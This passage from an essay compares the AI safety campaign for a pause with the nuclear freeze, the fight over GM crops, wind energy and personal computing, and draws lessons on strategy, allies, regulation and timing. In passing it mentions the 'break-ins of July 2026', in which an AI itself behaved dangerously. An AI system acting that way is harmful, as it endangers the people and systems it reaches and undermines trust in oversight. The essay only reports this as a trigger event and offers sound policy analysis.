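Some movements promote a technology instead of opposing one. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) studied advocacy groups that worked with private firms to spread alternative technologies, an idea Hara and Rosenbaum consider similar to Kling and Iacono's. Wind energy is one of Hess's cases. Early enthusiasts often imagined small turbines that a household or a village could own, but as the market grew, large energy companies built wind farms for the national grid. Electricity became cleaner, as the enthusiasts had hoped, but big companies still produced most of it and kept most of the control.

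Hess thinks established industries tend to take up alternative technologies and redesign them to suit themselves. Smith (2005), in *The Alternative Technology Movement*, follows activists who negotiated over technology in a similar way. He looks at how different social values enter a technology's design, and asks whether such campaigns run into the limits of technical solutions to social problems.

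The same could happen to AI safety, because it also makes tools, and companies gain most from the tools that make a model easier to sell. Safety methods could spread through the whole industry while the movement's idea of who should control them disappears, much as village ownership mostly did in wind power.

Personal computing was one of Kling and Iacono's five original cases. By 2007, according to Hara and Rosenbaum, it hardly counted as a specific movement anymore because personal computers had become a routine part of work and home life. Its advocates had also expected computers to bring about a better society, but people could buy the machines without sharing that hope. Testing AI models before release may likewise become routine, as fire inspections are. That would be a success for the testers, but it might leave the people who want to prohibit superintelligence with a smaller audience.

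### The cases side by side

| Case | Visible harm | Who would have to stop | Could outsiders check? | Security rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Yes, since Hiroshima | Two governments | Mostly, with existing monitoring | Central | Earlier talks, but no freeze |
| GM crops in Europe | None proven | A few seed companies, which supermarkets and governments could refuse | Yes, in fields and food | Slight | Approvals stopped; rules partly loosened in 2026 |
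| GM crops in the United States | None proven | The same companies, with fewer places to refuse them | Yes | Slight | Wide adoption |
| Wind energy | Not the main issue | Nobody | Not needed | Slight | Industry adopted and enlarged it |
| Personal computing | Not an issue | Nobody | Not needed | Slight | Routine use |
| AI safety | Some, since the break-ins of 2026 | A few leading developers, then anyone with a copy | Large training runs, probably; copies, hardly | Strong, between the United States and China | Some laws and company rules, but no pause |

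AI resembles nuclear weapons in that countries compete over it for security, and GM crops in that it depends on a few private companies. No case in the table combines these two features, so campaigners can't adopt the strategy from either case in full.

### Lessons that carry over to AI

Forsberg's demand that both sides halt is the easiest to reuse. She proposed it to people who feared that a halt by one side would help the other, and American senators raise the same objection about China today. Stop the AI Race has already tried a mutual demand, unlike the Freeze AI Now walkout. Reagan still attacked Forsberg's campaign, saying that a freeze would expose the country to "nuclear blackmail", but the mutual demand let voters who distrusted the Soviet Union support her proposal.

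The freeze campaign also suggests that protesters need allies who can draft a treaty. Knopf found that protest mattered most before talks began and, if talks succeeded, again when senators had to ratify the result. Officials and specialists did the work in between. Unlike the freeze campaign, which was short of such specialists, AI safety has many people who can write tests and technical standards, but its marches have drawn hundreds of people at most.

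Campaigners should also expect an answer like the one Reagan gave the nuclear freeze campaign. He agreed that the danger was terrible and promised that new technology would remove it, which made a halt seem unnecessary. AI companies can similarly promise that research will make superintelligence safe. The parallel is imperfect, since some AI safety methods are already in use, while Reagan's missile shield remained a research project throughout the freeze campaign. But a promise about future research is hard to disprove, and it can satisfy people who would otherwise have asked for a halt.

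Events can help a movement even if they prove little. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with GM crops, yet it helped the campaign against them. Harrison was unsure in 2023 whether AI would have a comparable "trigger event", and he stressed that such events work together with organised activism. The break-ins of July 2026 were much more relevant to AI safety than mad cow disease was to GM crops, because the AI itself behaved dangerously. Europe's governments stopped approving GM crops about three years after the first trigger events, so the absence of a pause a few months after the break-ins is weak evidence of their eventual effect.

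Harrison also recommended that AI protesters talk less about probabilities and more about injustice. GM campaigners accused a named company of doing wrong, while AI protesters had carried slogans about a 10% chance of extinction and blamed an arms race that no particular person or company had started. AI campaigns have since moved the way he suggested. He also proposed artists as allies, and the actors' union, which represents a similar group, has signed the Pro-Human declaration.

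The European rules on GM crops depended on how a plant was made, and gene editing weakened them. A limit on AI based on the amount of computing used in training could also become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with less. Rules based on what a model can do would last longer, but regulators would find them harder to apply before training starts.

### Where AI is different

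A missile factory has a location and a field of maize takes a season to grow, but a finished AI model is a file that people can copy at almost no cost. Once a developer lets people download it, nobody can recall it. The largest training runs are more like missile factories, because they need great numbers of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An agreement to stop training larger models could therefore work somewhat like a nuclear freeze, but a ban on using existing models could not.

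AI is also far more useful to its buyers than GM food was. Lovely points out that people adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer software, and that Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of any other company of its size. Worldwide GM seed sales were $2.3 billion in 1999. A European supermarket could drop GM food without its customers missing anything, but few companies that rely on AI for daily work would give it up so easily.

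This limits what a campaign aimed at buyers can achieve. In 2023 Harrison doubted that boycotts could stop AI development, partly because developers were already losing money and were not building for short-term profit. He also said that AI had too many uses to boycott and that companies gave many models away. The first reason is weaker now that companies such as Anthropic earn large revenues and want money from public shareholders. Large customers could at least insist on outside audits, which would cost them much less than doing without AI.

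Another of his reasons for optimism has weakened. He judged that biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying in 2023, spending more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. He thought that if activists could beat that industry, they might beat this one. But AI political committees on both sides spent $79 million on the 2026 American elections alone, and the industry could spend far more.

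Stricter rules may also spread less easily among American states than they did among European countries. Harrison expected companies to leave a state that restricted the training of advanced models. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then do not restrict training, so his prediction has not yet been properly tested. European governments could also block a weak rule for the whole union, whereas Congress can override a strict state law.

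The speed of AI development makes all of this harder. Maar cites the historian E. P. Thompson's view that most social movements last about six years, and that those that make no impact in that time will have little effect. The missile treaty of 1987 came seven years after Forsberg's Call. If the AI campaign began with the pause letter, six years would take it to March 2029, a year after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Thompson's figure is a rule of thumb, and AI safety had existed for two decades before the letter, but a campaign for a pause has less time than the freeze had.

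An equal freeze would also be harder to offer in AI. Forsberg could tell both superpowers that they would stop at the same level. AI companies and countries are at different stages, and each thinks its position could change within months. A pause would favor whoever is ahead, so a country that believes it is behind has a reason to refuse.

### Where the cases disagree

The movement with the largest protest was not the most successful. The nuclear freeze movement brought out nearly a million people on one day and did not win a freeze, while Harrison found no European protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands. This is somewhat encouraging for AI groups whose marches are small, but the European protests worked because public opinion, friendly parties and national vetoes were already on their side.

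Visible harm does not explain the results either. Pictures of Hiroshima were widely seen, yet the nuclear freeze failed as a policy. Europe stopped approving GM crops although nobody had shown that they had hurt anyone. These cases are evidence against AI campaigners who think that only a disaster will bring a pause, and also against those who think that a disaster surely would.

The lessons about tactics and allies also conflict. Freeze leaders worked hard to seem respectable and won endorsements, which politicians then turned into a weaker resolution. GM campaigners trespassed and destroyed crops without losing the support of mainstream groups, but their tactics are a poor model for AI safety. Harrison advised against sabotaging chip production because the evidence he reviewed suggested that violence drives people away and governments would probably respond harshly. Unlike opponents of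 Monsanto, the AI safety movement also has sympathisers inside the companies, whose help it might lose if protests were disruptive.

Alliances with politicians helped in Europe, where Green parties in government shared the protesters' aim. They helped much less in Washington, where many members of Congress liked the nuclear freeze mainly as a slogan. The number of politicians who sign a statement on superintelligence therefore matters less than the number who would still vote for a limit if their country had to give something up.

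Security rivalry seems to best explain the gap between the two results, but an earlier nuclear campaign complicates that explanation. According to Knopf, protests in the 1950s against weapons tests, which spread radioactive fallout, pushed President Eisenhower to put a test ban ahead of the arms control ideas he preferred. In 1963, at the height of the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from far away. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. Rival powers accepted a limit where they could check on each other, which is a reason for AI campaigners to begin with the largest training sites.
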